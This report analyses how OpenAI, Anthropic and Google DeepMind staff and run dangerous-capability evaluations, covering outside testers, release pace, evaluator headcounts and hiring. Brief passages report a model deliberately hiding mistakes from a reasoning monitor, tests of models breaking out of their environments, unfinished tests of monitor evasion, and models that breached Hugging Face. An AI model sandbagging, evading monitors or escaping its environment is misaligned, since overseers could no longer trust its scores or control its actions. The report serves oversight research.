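OpenAI's contracts give it considerable control over publication. Excerpts it released in November 2025 treat a supplier's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, and require the supplier to get written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has allowed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Under one excerpt, however, researchers can publish noncommercial work without approval if it relies only on the public version of a model.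 A tester with that contract could repeat an experiment after launch and publish the results, but would need approval to report a danger visible only in the version without safeguards.

Some developers keep the names of their outside testers secret. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one company said it had used outside organizations but preferred not to identify them. Without the names, outsiders cannot check the testers' qualifications or find out whether they have other business with the company.

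Outside testers often get access too late or for too short a time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI replied that external red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. The red teamers may have done good work, but OpenAI selected them, so citing them cannot settle a dispute about independence. The next month OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on designing valid tests.

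Individual experts have the least secure work. A member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network could go a year without an assignment, and an entrant in a bounty program can work for weeks and earn nothing. OpenAI noted that network members are free to take other work, though their projects may stay confidential indefinitely. Anthropic says it is committed to fair pay for the crowd workers its suppliers employ and includes standards for their well-being in its contracts.

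Casual work can also make the tests less accurate. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts. A biologist who spends five hours a year testing new models has little chance to become skilled with them, and may underestimate how dangerous they are. Pairing each biologist with an expert in language models, as Anthropic and Frontier Design did, reduces this problem but takes twice as many people.

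## Whether staffing kept pace with the number of models to test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released twice as many new versions of their main language models in 2025 as in 2024, and by October 2026 they had released more that year than in all of 2025. The count below includes each version once, regardless of how many sizes it came in, and leaves out minor updates and image and speech models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October |
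|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo) | 2 (GPT-4o, o1) | 6 (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2) | 6 (GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1) |
| Anthropic | 4 (Claude 1, 1.3, 2, 2.1) | 2 (Claude 3, 3.5) | 4 (Claude 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5) | 7 (Claude 4.6, Mythos Preview, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.1, 5.5) |
| Google | 2 (PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0) | 2 (Gemini 1.5, 2.0) | 2 (Gemini 2.5, 3) | At least 4 (Gemini 3.1, 3.7, 3.8, 4) |
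| Total | 8 | 6 | 12 | At least 17 |

Each size of a model may need its own tests, so the number of system cards is a better guide to evaluators' work. *Anthropic's large language models* lists six models for 2023, six for 2024 and seven for 2025. Anthropic published one card in 2023, which covered three of that year's models, then three cards in 2024 and six in 2025. Through 2025, its evaluators' work grew mainly because the company assessed more of its models separately. In 2026, Anthropic released models faster. It had published twelve cards by October, including five for the models that its *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026) dates from July onward.

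The other two companies also write cards for much more than their flagship models. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google published or updated at least seven between August 26 and November 5, 2026, and only one was for Gemini 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of two models. OpenAI put these versions into ChatGPT on August 6 but kept the July versions in its coding product.

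### Longer cards and more tests

Anthropic's system cards grew from 150 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025) to 212 for Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later (*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026). The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is about as long, but only 45 of its pages cover cybersecurity and the risks in the company's scaling policy (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Another 49 cover alignment, 40 ordinary capabilities and 27 the model's welfare. A longer card is therefore weak evidence of more testing for dangerous capabilities.

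OpenAI's cards are shorter than Anthropic's, and *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on one OpenAI card, called it "stingy" by comparison. The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5 pages, 16 of them on frontier risks. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 had 17 pages, 8 of them on frontier risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google later moved this material into separate documents such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

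The number of tests has changed more than the list of subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, covered the four risks in the company's first framework, and the card for GPT-6 Astra covers the three risks in its second. Within biology, OpenAI reported four tests for o3 and ten for Astra, two of which it was about to retire. Google had no biology tests in its 2024 suite and reported six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all multiple-choice.

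### How many people the tests would need

Suppose a hypothetical developer releases six models a year and tests each one for four kinds of danger, once during development and once before launch. That makes 48 rounds of testing a year (4 × 6 × 2). If each round takes six person-weeks, the total is 288 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff working 46 weeks each.

| Releases a year | Person-weeks per round | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
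|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 288 | About 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 576 | About 12.5 |
| 12 | 3, after automation | 288 | About 6 |

Monthly releases double the number of staff needed unless automation halves the labor in each round. Even the higher number is small for a company with thousands of employees, so the leading developers can afford enough people to run tests like these.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each release in this example takes 48 person-weeks, or eight weeks of work for six people, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. A company that wanted to finish in one week would need 48 people, and most of them would have little to do until the next launch.

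Replacing tests that models now pass easily takes additional work. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had PhD scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about each on errors that would make the procedure fail. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to provide human scores. OpenAI now believes models may be close to the highest useful score and is considering retiring the test.

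OpenAI also replaced two tests of biological design with three that use unpublished laboratory data, and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds. By reading transcripts, staff had found that some versions of the model inferred from the name of a software setting in one of the old tests that each question had a single right answer. If a company replaced five tests a year at 20 person-weeks each (again, illustrative figures), it would need about two more full-time staff, not counting outside scientists.

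### Less time for each model

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In 2024 its Preparedness team tested GPT-4o in one week. A member of the team told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team member also said they were "rethinking our whole way of doing it". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

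Outside red teamers had tested successive versions of GPT-4o since early March, so not all of the testing took place in that single week. A short final round can also be adequate if staff have recently tested a similar version and left a safety margin. But the team's own account suggests that it did not see the week as a good precedent for future launches.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that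 it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run overnight, but a weaker one for biology, where the more informative studies need people and laboratories.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well the model can evade monitoring when acting as an agent. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after launch, because staff had configured the test wrongly. However, OpenAI did slow work on Astra when its cyber results were alarming, as Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Neither case is strong evidence about routine launches, when evaluators have no alarming result to justify asking for more time.

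Companies also save time by testing some models less. Fortune reported that in 2025 Google promised a full safety report only "once per model family", and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, which is the same model using more computing power per answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk.

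This is sensible if the weaker model is weaker at everything dangerous. Haiku 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on most tests, but it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic noticed because it had run that test on Haiku anyway.

### What models do and what people still do

Models now do much of the repetitive work of evaluation, including running tasks, grading answers and writing tests. Anthropic checked the honesty of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by running about 4,100 simulated sessions and having another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. In a different test, one Claude model creates situations that might lead another to break out of its test environment, then observes the result. OpenAI uses attacker models to write prompts meant to defeat its safeguards.

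Most of these examples concern alignment and safeguards. Tests for dangerous capabilities are easiest to automate when a program can check the answer, as in a multiple-choice quiz or a hacking task where the model must retrieve a secret password. Even a hacking task may need a judge to decide whether the model used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a public test of this kind, the judge was the same model that had taken the test.

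Astra's ability to do badly on purpose also limits automated testing. When OpenAI told it to hide deliberate mistakes on a quiz about weapons-related knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of them, but nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI ordered the deception, the result is evidence of Astra's ability and doesn't show whether it would choose to deceive. It is still a reason to keep people who can recognize a suspiciously low score.

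Threat modeling, laboratory studies and much expert red teaming still require people. People also catch mistakes that an automated grader might miss. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that were guesses. Experts don't always agree. Two chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a score of zero. More experts would make such ratings more reliable, but someone would still have to find out why the experts disagreed.

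The final judgment is the hardest part to automate because the thresholds describe real-world harm, which the tests only approximate. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic still had difficulty determining whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It also classified a result on harmful manipulation as inconclusive, partly because the model had practiced on simulated people.

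### Do the results support the conclusions?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, makes two main criticisms. First, companies published strong scores without explaining why the scores indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the High threshold and did not specify what result would have changed that conclusion. Google did not compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores with a human baseline. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but rarely explained what they meant.

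His second criticism was that companies did too little to draw out their models' abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the difference. Google raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. He picked these examples, so they don't establish how common the problem was, but they show that it could be large enough to reverse a conclusion.

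Developers have since answered part of the first criticism by publishing the results that would worry them, so readers can see how far a model is from those results. OpenAI's card for Astra gives a threshold for each biology test and explains where it came from. On a virology test, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among experts, and Astra scored about 56%. Because the model refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count refusals as correct. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High capability, and OpenAI treated it as High. For AI research, Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score 85% on an internal engineering test, and reported 55.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

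It is easier to check whether a model meets the new thresholds than to justify where they were set. OpenAI set its thresholds for the most dangerous biological abilities through internal discussion and the expert survey, and calls them preliminary. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the Astra card, found several of the card's claims unjustified, including the claim that the model cannot hide its reasoning in ordinary text.

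Reports have also included little about who ran the evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard, and recommended more disclosure where they lacked detail. Without information about the evaluators, readers cannot tell whether a weak result reflects the model's limits or the tester's inexperience.

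### Would more staff fix this?

More staff would help most with drawing out models' abilities. Google's evaluators raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores considerably in a few weeks, and a larger team could do the same for more models. Extra people could also build new tests before the old ones stop being useful. Explaining the results would take much less labor, and Stein-Perlman thought it "should be easy". Companies that leave out explanations are therefore probably unwilling to publish them more than they are short of staff.

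A larger team can test more subjects at once, but it cannot shorten an uplift study that needs eight weeks in a laboratory. A company that releases a model every month has to run such a study on an earlier model and argue that the result still applies, or delay the launch. More staff would also not quickly settle how much evaluators can infer about the risk of an attack from a score on a virology quiz. That is a research problem, and the people who could work on it are often busy with the next release.

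A threshold also works only if someone has the authority to apply it. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026) reports that in July 2026 outside experts thought the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face might already have reached a level at which the company's policy required a pause. Better testing might have settled the question earlier, but the testing team would still have needed someone with the power to order the pause.

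## How many evaluators the developers employ

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably employed between 50 and 160 people whose main job was to test models for dangerous capabilities. Nobody has published a total, so this range is this report's estimate, based on partial figures and several assumptions.

Outsiders have trouble counting evaluators even when they can find employees' names. Many technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", whether they train models or test them. People also divide their time between evaluation and other work. An engineer on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team might build a hacking test one month and a tool for repairing software the next.

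The word "safety" causes the most confusion about how many evaluators a developer employs. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, board member Zico Kolter said about 200 people at the company worked on safety. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a copy of a live report by The Verge's Hayden Field, lists the groups he described: Safety Systems (whose work includes some evaluations), Preparedness, an alignment team, a model policy team (which writes the specification for how models should behave), and other teams that do investigations. Only Preparedness and part of Safety Systems fit the definition of evaluation staff, so OpenAI has far fewer than 200 evaluators.

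### Three totals that do not fit together

The broadest count of company staff is a "rough estimate" by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. Mentat objected that the count leaves "safety" undefined, although alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

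The percentage also depends on how recent the company totals are. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post from the same month, put Anthropic at about 1,500 employees. But Anthropic had about 2,300 the previous December, and if it grew steadily from then until September, it had about 3,300 by the end of March. If Olson's total used the blog's number, correcting it would reduce her 3.4% to about 2.9%.

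Her percentage is safety staff as a share of all employees, including people in sales and administration. Dividing by researchers alone can give a much higher figure. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, an essay from 2022, estimated that the company had about 100 people in capabilities research, 30 in alignment research and 15 in policy research. By that estimate, alignment researchers were about 21% of its research staff.

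Kolter's figure is hard to reconcile with Olson's. If OpenAI accounts for 200 of her 373 people, only 173 remain for the other three companies, including xAI, whose team has just two or three. Google DeepMind's alignment and evaluation team had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, and the responsibility team that Google transferred in 2026 had about 90. Those two teams would total 120 to 140 people even if the first had not grown since 2024.

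That would leave Anthropic with about 30 to 50 safety staff. This seems too few, because they would have to include the Frontier Red Team, which had about 15 people in September 2025, and everyone at the company working on alignment, interpretability and safeguards. Olson may have used a narrower definition than Kolter, which would mean fewer than 200 of her 373 people worked at OpenAI. She may also have missed people at Google or Anthropic. In either case, subtracting one figure from the other does not give a reliable count for Anthropic.

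A public tally from September 2025 counted about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other nontechnical work. It included 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Kolter's number for OpenAI, given in 2026, is more than 13 times the tally's 15.

Most of that gap must come from definitions. The tally counted teams that worked full time on technical safety research, and its author estimated the size of company teams partly from their research agendas and publications. That method misses people who run tests for a launch and never publish a paper. One reader was surprised at how few people the tally gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author conceded the numbers might be too low. Another objected that much safety work happens at organizations that don't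 call themselves AI safety groups. Some employees of safety organizations do other work, which inflates the count, but that reader expected the undercounting to be larger.

The tally is more useful for counting evaluators outside the companies. It counted 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The total of 100 is about the midpoint of the range for all three developers, although Apollo and the institute also do research other than dangerous capability testing.

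### What each way of counting gets wrong

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, are the easiest place for an outsider to start. A search for "AI safety" tends to overcount evaluators because it includes content moderators, policy staff and former employees who have not updated their pages. A search for "dangerous capability evaluations" tends to undercount them because it misses people with generic titles, and people who study how terrorists might use a model have good reason not to advertise their work.

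Credits in system cards, papers and policies connect named people to a piece of work, but they usually overstate the number of dedicated evaluators because they include anyone who helped, as with the 47 people Google credited for the second version of its framework. A paper may also list authors from other organizations. If a company credits nobody by name, counting credits misses all of its evaluators.

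Job advertisements are a poor basis for a headcount, though they are good evidence of which skills a company lacks. One advertisement can lead to several hires or to none, and a company with high turnover may advertise constantly without growing. Advertisements also exclude people who transfer from another team.

Statements from people who know the company can be more accurate, but speakers choose their own definitions. OpenAI faced criticism for dissolving two safety teams, so it had reason to prefer a broad definition, while critics have reason to prefer a narrow one. Fortune (2024), which interviewed the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company. If that count and Kolter's covered the same kind of work, OpenAI's safety staff would have grown more than twelvefold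 in about two years. Kolter much more likely included product safety and other work that the 2024 count left out.

Securities filings are the best source for a company's total headcount, because investors can sue over false statements. One example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. US rules generally require a company to describe its workforce, but not to report how many employees test for dangerous capabilities. Filings can therefore be used to calculate evaluators' share of a company's staff only after the number of evaluators has been estimated another way.

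A survey could solve the problem of definitions by asking every company the same question, but many companies do not reply. In July 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute's 2026 survey included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Only OpenAI and Zhipu answered both surveys, so the results cannot show an industry trend. Companies that are proud of their teams may also be more willing to reply, which would inflate the average.

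### An estimate for the three largest developers

The estimate counts only dedicated evaluators, not contractors or other safety staff. It covers roughly the first half of 2026, before OpenAI and Google reorganized their teams.

| Company | Assumptions for the low estimate | Low | Assumptions for the high estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One-tenth of 200 safety staff | 20 | 40 people in Preparedness and 20 evaluators in Safety Systems | 60 |
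| Anthropic | Two-thirds of a Frontier Red Team of 15 | 10 | A Frontier Red Team of 30, all evaluators, and 10 evaluators elsewhere | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 people in Frontier Safety and 10 in the responsibility team | 20 | 32 people in Frontier Safety and 30 in the responsibility team | 62 |
| Total | | 50 | | 162 |

For OpenAI, the low estimate allows six or seven people for each of the three main risks in its framework. The high estimate starts from Kolter's list of four named teams and others that do investigations. If those others count as a fifth group, an equal split would give Preparedness 40 people, though there is no evidence that the groups were equal. The estimate then adds 20 people for evaluators in Safety Systems, some of whom may have worked on ordinary product safety.

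The low estimate for Anthropic assumes that the Frontier Red Team did not grow after September 2025 and that a third of its members mainly built defensive tools or did other research. The high estimate assumes that the team doubled, which is generous because Anthropic still called it small in an early 2026 advert. The count of ten evaluators elsewhere allows for people who test autonomy in the Alignment team and people who run biology tests, because it is unclear which team runs those tests.

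Google's evaluators are the hardest to count because they worked on at least two teams. The low estimate for Frontier Safety assumes no growth since August 2024, when an even split of the alignment team would have given it 10 people. The high estimate starts from the upper figure of 17 and adds two years of growth at 37% a year, close to the rate the whole team had reported, which gives 32. The responsibility team's 90 people also studied how chatbots affect users, so the table counts only 10 to 30 of them as evaluators.

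The true total is more likely to be around 100 than near 50 or 160, because the assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction at all three companies for it to be near either end. The definition of an evaluator could still shift all three estimates together. For example, counting people who spend half the week on safeguards would raise all of them.

The low numbers are plausible given the work involved. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier, routine tests of 6 to 12 releases a year would take about 6 to 12.5 full-time staff, and replacing outdated tests would take about two more. Ten people at Anthropic could have handled 6 releases a year with little time to spare, and twenty at OpenAI could have handled 12, though they would have had trouble running large human studies as well.

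#### Everyone who contributes

Many more people, such as alignment researchers, engineers and lawyers, help with evaluations as part of another job. A count of everyone who contributes would be several times the number of dedicated evaluators.

One low estimate takes Olson's 373 people, removes xAI's few, and assumes that half of the remaining 370 did some evaluation work. That gives 185, including the dedicated evaluators. A higher estimate includes everyone in the relevant safety groups:

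- OpenAI has the 200 people Kolter described.
- Google DeepMind has 184. This adds the 90 people in the responsibility team to an alignment team that grew from 50 to 94 at 37% a year for two years.
- Anthropic has about 147, if safety staff made up the same share of the company as at OpenAI (200 of about 4,500, or 4.4%) and Anthropic had 3,300 employees.

The total is about 530. It may still exclude people outside the safety groups, such as engineers on a training team who spend a few days fixing a test. But it also includes people who probably contributed nothing to dangerous capability evaluations, such as some of OpenAI's investigators.

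Contributor counts are a poor measure of labor. If 200 contributors each spent a tenth of their working time on evaluations, their work would equal that of 20 full-time employees. A company could therefore make its evaluation team look much larger than it is by counting every contributor as evaluation staff.

### Did evaluators grow faster than their companies?

The number of evaluators at Anthropic probably did not grow faster than the company. The Frontier Red Team's share of employees fell from about 1.2% in December 2024 to about 0.8% in September 2025. Anthropic may have had 3,300 employees in March 2026. The high estimate of 40 evaluators, which assumes that the team had doubled and that ten more evaluators worked elsewhere, would be about 1.2% of that total, the same share as in December 2024. The low estimate of 10 would be 0.3%.

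It is less clear whether OpenAI's evaluation staff kept pace with the company, because nobody has published the size of its early Preparedness team. OpenAI's workforce grew from 375 in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to Pasricha, and then almost sixfold to about 4,500 in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish. If Aleksander Madry and the two early hires he named in December 2023 were the whole team, it would have needed about 18 evaluators by March 2026 to keep pace, slightly below the low estimate. If the team already had ten people, it would have needed about 58, close to the high estimate.

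OpenAI's safety staff as a whole appear to have become a smaller share of the company. The 30 alignment researchers in the 2022 essay would have been 8% of the 375 people OpenAI employed in February 2023. The 200 safety staff Kolter counted were about 4.4% of the company in 2026. His count included several kinds of safety work besides alignment, so counting the same kinds of work at both dates would probably show a steeper fall.

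There is no good way to tell whether evaluators became a larger share of Google DeepMind's staff without separate headcounts for Frontier Safety and for the whole company over the same years.

Across the companies, 50 to 160 evaluators would be about 0.5% to 1.5% of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count. That total includes xAI, whose two or three safety staff would barely change the result. The share will fall as the companies grow unless they also hire more evaluators. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, mainly by hiring for product development, engineering, research and sales. To maintain its March share, OpenAI would need 36 to 107 evaluators, compared with the estimated 20 to 60 in the first half of the year.

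## Where the evaluators came from

Most of the evaluators whose earlier careers are public came to OpenAI or Anthropic from government, computer security, physics or consumer technology rather than AI safety research. Google DeepMind is the main exception, because it developed many of its tests inside an alignment group. The evidence covers only a few people, most of them managers, so it shows which routes exist more reliably than how many evaluators took each one.

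One way to compare careers is to sort people by the job they held just before they took on evaluation work. The four possible origins are:

- a safety team at the same company
- a capabilities team at the same company
- safety work at another organization
- another field, such as biology, security, physics, government or product engineering

A person who built more capable models for a rival fits none of these neatly, and counts below as coming from another field.

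### Nine careers

The table covers nine people who have carried out, led or supervised evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic. One is unnamed because they have no public role.

| Person | Role in evaluation | Previous job | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Adviser to the UK prime minister | Another field |
| Keane Lucas | Researcher on the Frontier Red Team | US Air Force officer and security researcher | Another field |
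| Unnamed | Researcher on the Frontier Red Team | Doctoral student in physics | Another field |
| Aleksander Madry | First head of OpenAI's Preparedness team | Professor at MIT | Another field |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Second head of Preparedness | Technical fellow at LinkedIn | Another field |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Third head of Preparedness | Technical staff at Anthropic | Safety work elsewhere |
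| Lilian Weng | Helped oversee Preparedness in 2024 | OpenAI's safety lead | Safety team |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems at OpenAI | Safety staff at OpenAI | Safety team |
| Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems at OpenAI | Leader of safety teams at OpenAI | Safety team |

Five of the nine came from another field, three from a safety team at the same company, one from safety work elsewhere and none from a capabilities team. But Weng, Heidecke and Jain supervised evaluations along with much other safety work, so they do not fit the definition of evaluation staff. Five of the other six came from another field.

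#### Anthropic

Graham started at Anthropic in November 2022, four months after leaving Downing Street, where he had been the prime minister's lead adviser on AI, research funding and technology security. According to his CV on the US Congress's website, he earned an Oxford doctorate in machine learning and wrote the first 5,000 lines of code for a biology project at X, Google's research lab for ambitious inventions. This background equipped him to judge both biological tests and their importance to governments. He also had a slight connection to safety research, as a co-author of a 2020 paper on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable.

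He describes his job at Anthropic as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". "Enhancing" could mean getting a model to perform at its best in a test or making it more capable. If it means the latter, some members of the team also do capabilities work. Graham puts the team at 15 researchers, in line with press reports, and says he also directed dozens of outside contractors.

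Lucas was a cyberspace operations officer in the Air Force and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on using machine learning to detect malware, according to InfoconDB's *Keane Lucas*. At Anthropic he tests models' hacking abilities, which is close to his earlier work. The unnamed researcher made a bigger change, from physics at the University of California, Berkeley, to threat modeling and tests of cyber misuse. That history comes from the directory LLM People, a weaker source than a CV or a conference biography.

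#### OpenAI

Madry directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead its AI Policy Forum, according to CNBC. He was an academic expert on machine learning, but his background could also reasonably count as safety work elsewhere if that category includes research on reliable AI.

Candela's background is the hardest to classify, because he had years of experience in reducing harm from AI, but in subjects far from biological weapons or hacking. After a doctorate in machine learning in Denmark, he led a team at Microsoft that predicted which ads people would click. At Facebook, he worked on ad delivery and later built the Applied Machine Learning group, whose platform ran all of the company's AI products, according to a biography from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit on whose board he served. In 2018 he turned to the responsible use of AI at Facebook, including fairness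 and bias in its algorithms. He did related work at LinkedIn, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025).

Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a profile on a recruiting site, dates his time as head of Preparedness from March 2024. Reuters (2024) reported that he and Weng were taking over that July, so March is probably when he joined OpenAI. According to the same profile, he chaired the Safety Advisory Group while he ran the team. He therefore led both the team that prepared the evidence on a model and the group that reviewed that evidence.

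Scandinaro came from Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety, according to The Decoder. He had been there only nine months. For almost three years before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he helped make Gemini more capable by working on synthetic data (computer-generated training material). Earlier he had worked at the software companies Palantir and Unity and at a robotics project called Everyday Robots, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026).

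OpenAI promoted the managers of its wider safety organization from within. Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Weng left to help found the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Zeff reported for Wired in July 2026 that Jain had led other safety teams at OpenAI before she replaced Heidecke.

OpenAI's safety staff also included people from safety organizations. Campbell writes in *Speaker Bio* that she began in engineering research at the BBC, then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, and the Partnership on AI. She then led a team at OpenAI that worked on the responsible use of language models. She is not in the table because that job was not primarily dangerous capability evaluation, but evaluators could have taken the same route.

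### How far the sample can be trusted

None of the six evaluators moved from an alignment team at the same company. How many came from safety work elsewhere depends on a few judgment calls. If Madry and Candela count, three did and the other three came from other fields. If they don't count, and Scandinaro's origin is taken to be his longer job at Google, all six came from other fields.

Even so, a fair number of evaluators could have transferred from safety teams at their own companies. If 30% had, a random sample of six would include none of them about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). These six are also far from random, since four of them led teams and three of those held the same post one after another. Companies often look outside for a leader with a reputation while filling junior jobs from within.

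Less senior staff at Preparedness could have different backgrounds from the team's heads, who had decades of experience or had worked at several large technology companies. After Madry left, a 2020 Harvard graduate ran the team's day-to-day operations, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

The sample also has no one from Google DeepMind, where transfers from alignment are most likely. Some evaluators in its alignment group had probably done alignment research first. Adding them could change the totals considerably, because just six would outnumber the five people from other fields.

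Transfers from capabilities teams are the easiest to miss. An engineer who moves from training models to testing them usually keeps the same employer and job title, and gets no press coverage. So the zero in the table is only weak evidence that such transfers are rare.

The people credited in a system card or evaluation paper would be a better sample, since they would include junior staff. The sample would still favor people who publish, and anyone classifying the people in it would first have to establish whose main job was evaluation.

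### What the job adverts asked for

Job adverts for less senior roles suggest that companies wanted to recruit from far beyond safety research. In 2023 OpenAI sought a national security threat researcher and a research engineer for Preparedness, and Anthropic sought a scientist to work on cyber risks.

In February 2025 Heaton linked to seven listings for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, two for engineers and five for subject specialists, though some were for the same job in different cities. This was an ambitious round of hiring for a team of about 11, but by September the team had grown by only about four.

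Heaton thought the engineering job was ideal for generalists interested in AI, and especially encouraged people who worked on computer infrastructure elsewhere to apply. The engineers would build sealed test environments, tools to analyze results, and software that lets a model act as an agent and perform as well as possible. An undated Anthropic advert for this kind of engineer described the work as "at the core" of carrying out the company's scaling policy. Besides threat modeling, the specialists would run large experiments, predict when dangerous abilities might appear, and build safe demonstrations for experts.

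These jobs did not require a background in alignment, and Google was similarly open to outsiders that year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted a new head of Preparedness with experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, and the ability to turn research into working controls. Someone from a bank's risk department could qualify if they knew enough about AI.

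The 2026 adverts reflected the Frontier Red Team's turn toward defense. In one, for an engineer to work on autonomy, Anthropic asked how to defend a world in which people might use powerful, self-improving AI systems as weapons. A copy of Anthropic's cyber advert on the job site CareerBuilder lists 26 skill tags, including malware, threat modeling, software patches, robotics and government, but not alignment research. Some tags, such as "team player", are too general to mean much, but the others describe a security engineer who can also build things and explain them to officials.

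| Period | Examples of people sought | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Threat researcher, research engineer, cyber scientist | Start a testing program |
| 2025 | Infrastructure engineers, specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy | Run tests regularly and extend them |
| 2026 | Security and robotics engineers, threat modelers, nuclear engineer | Test new abilities and build defenses |

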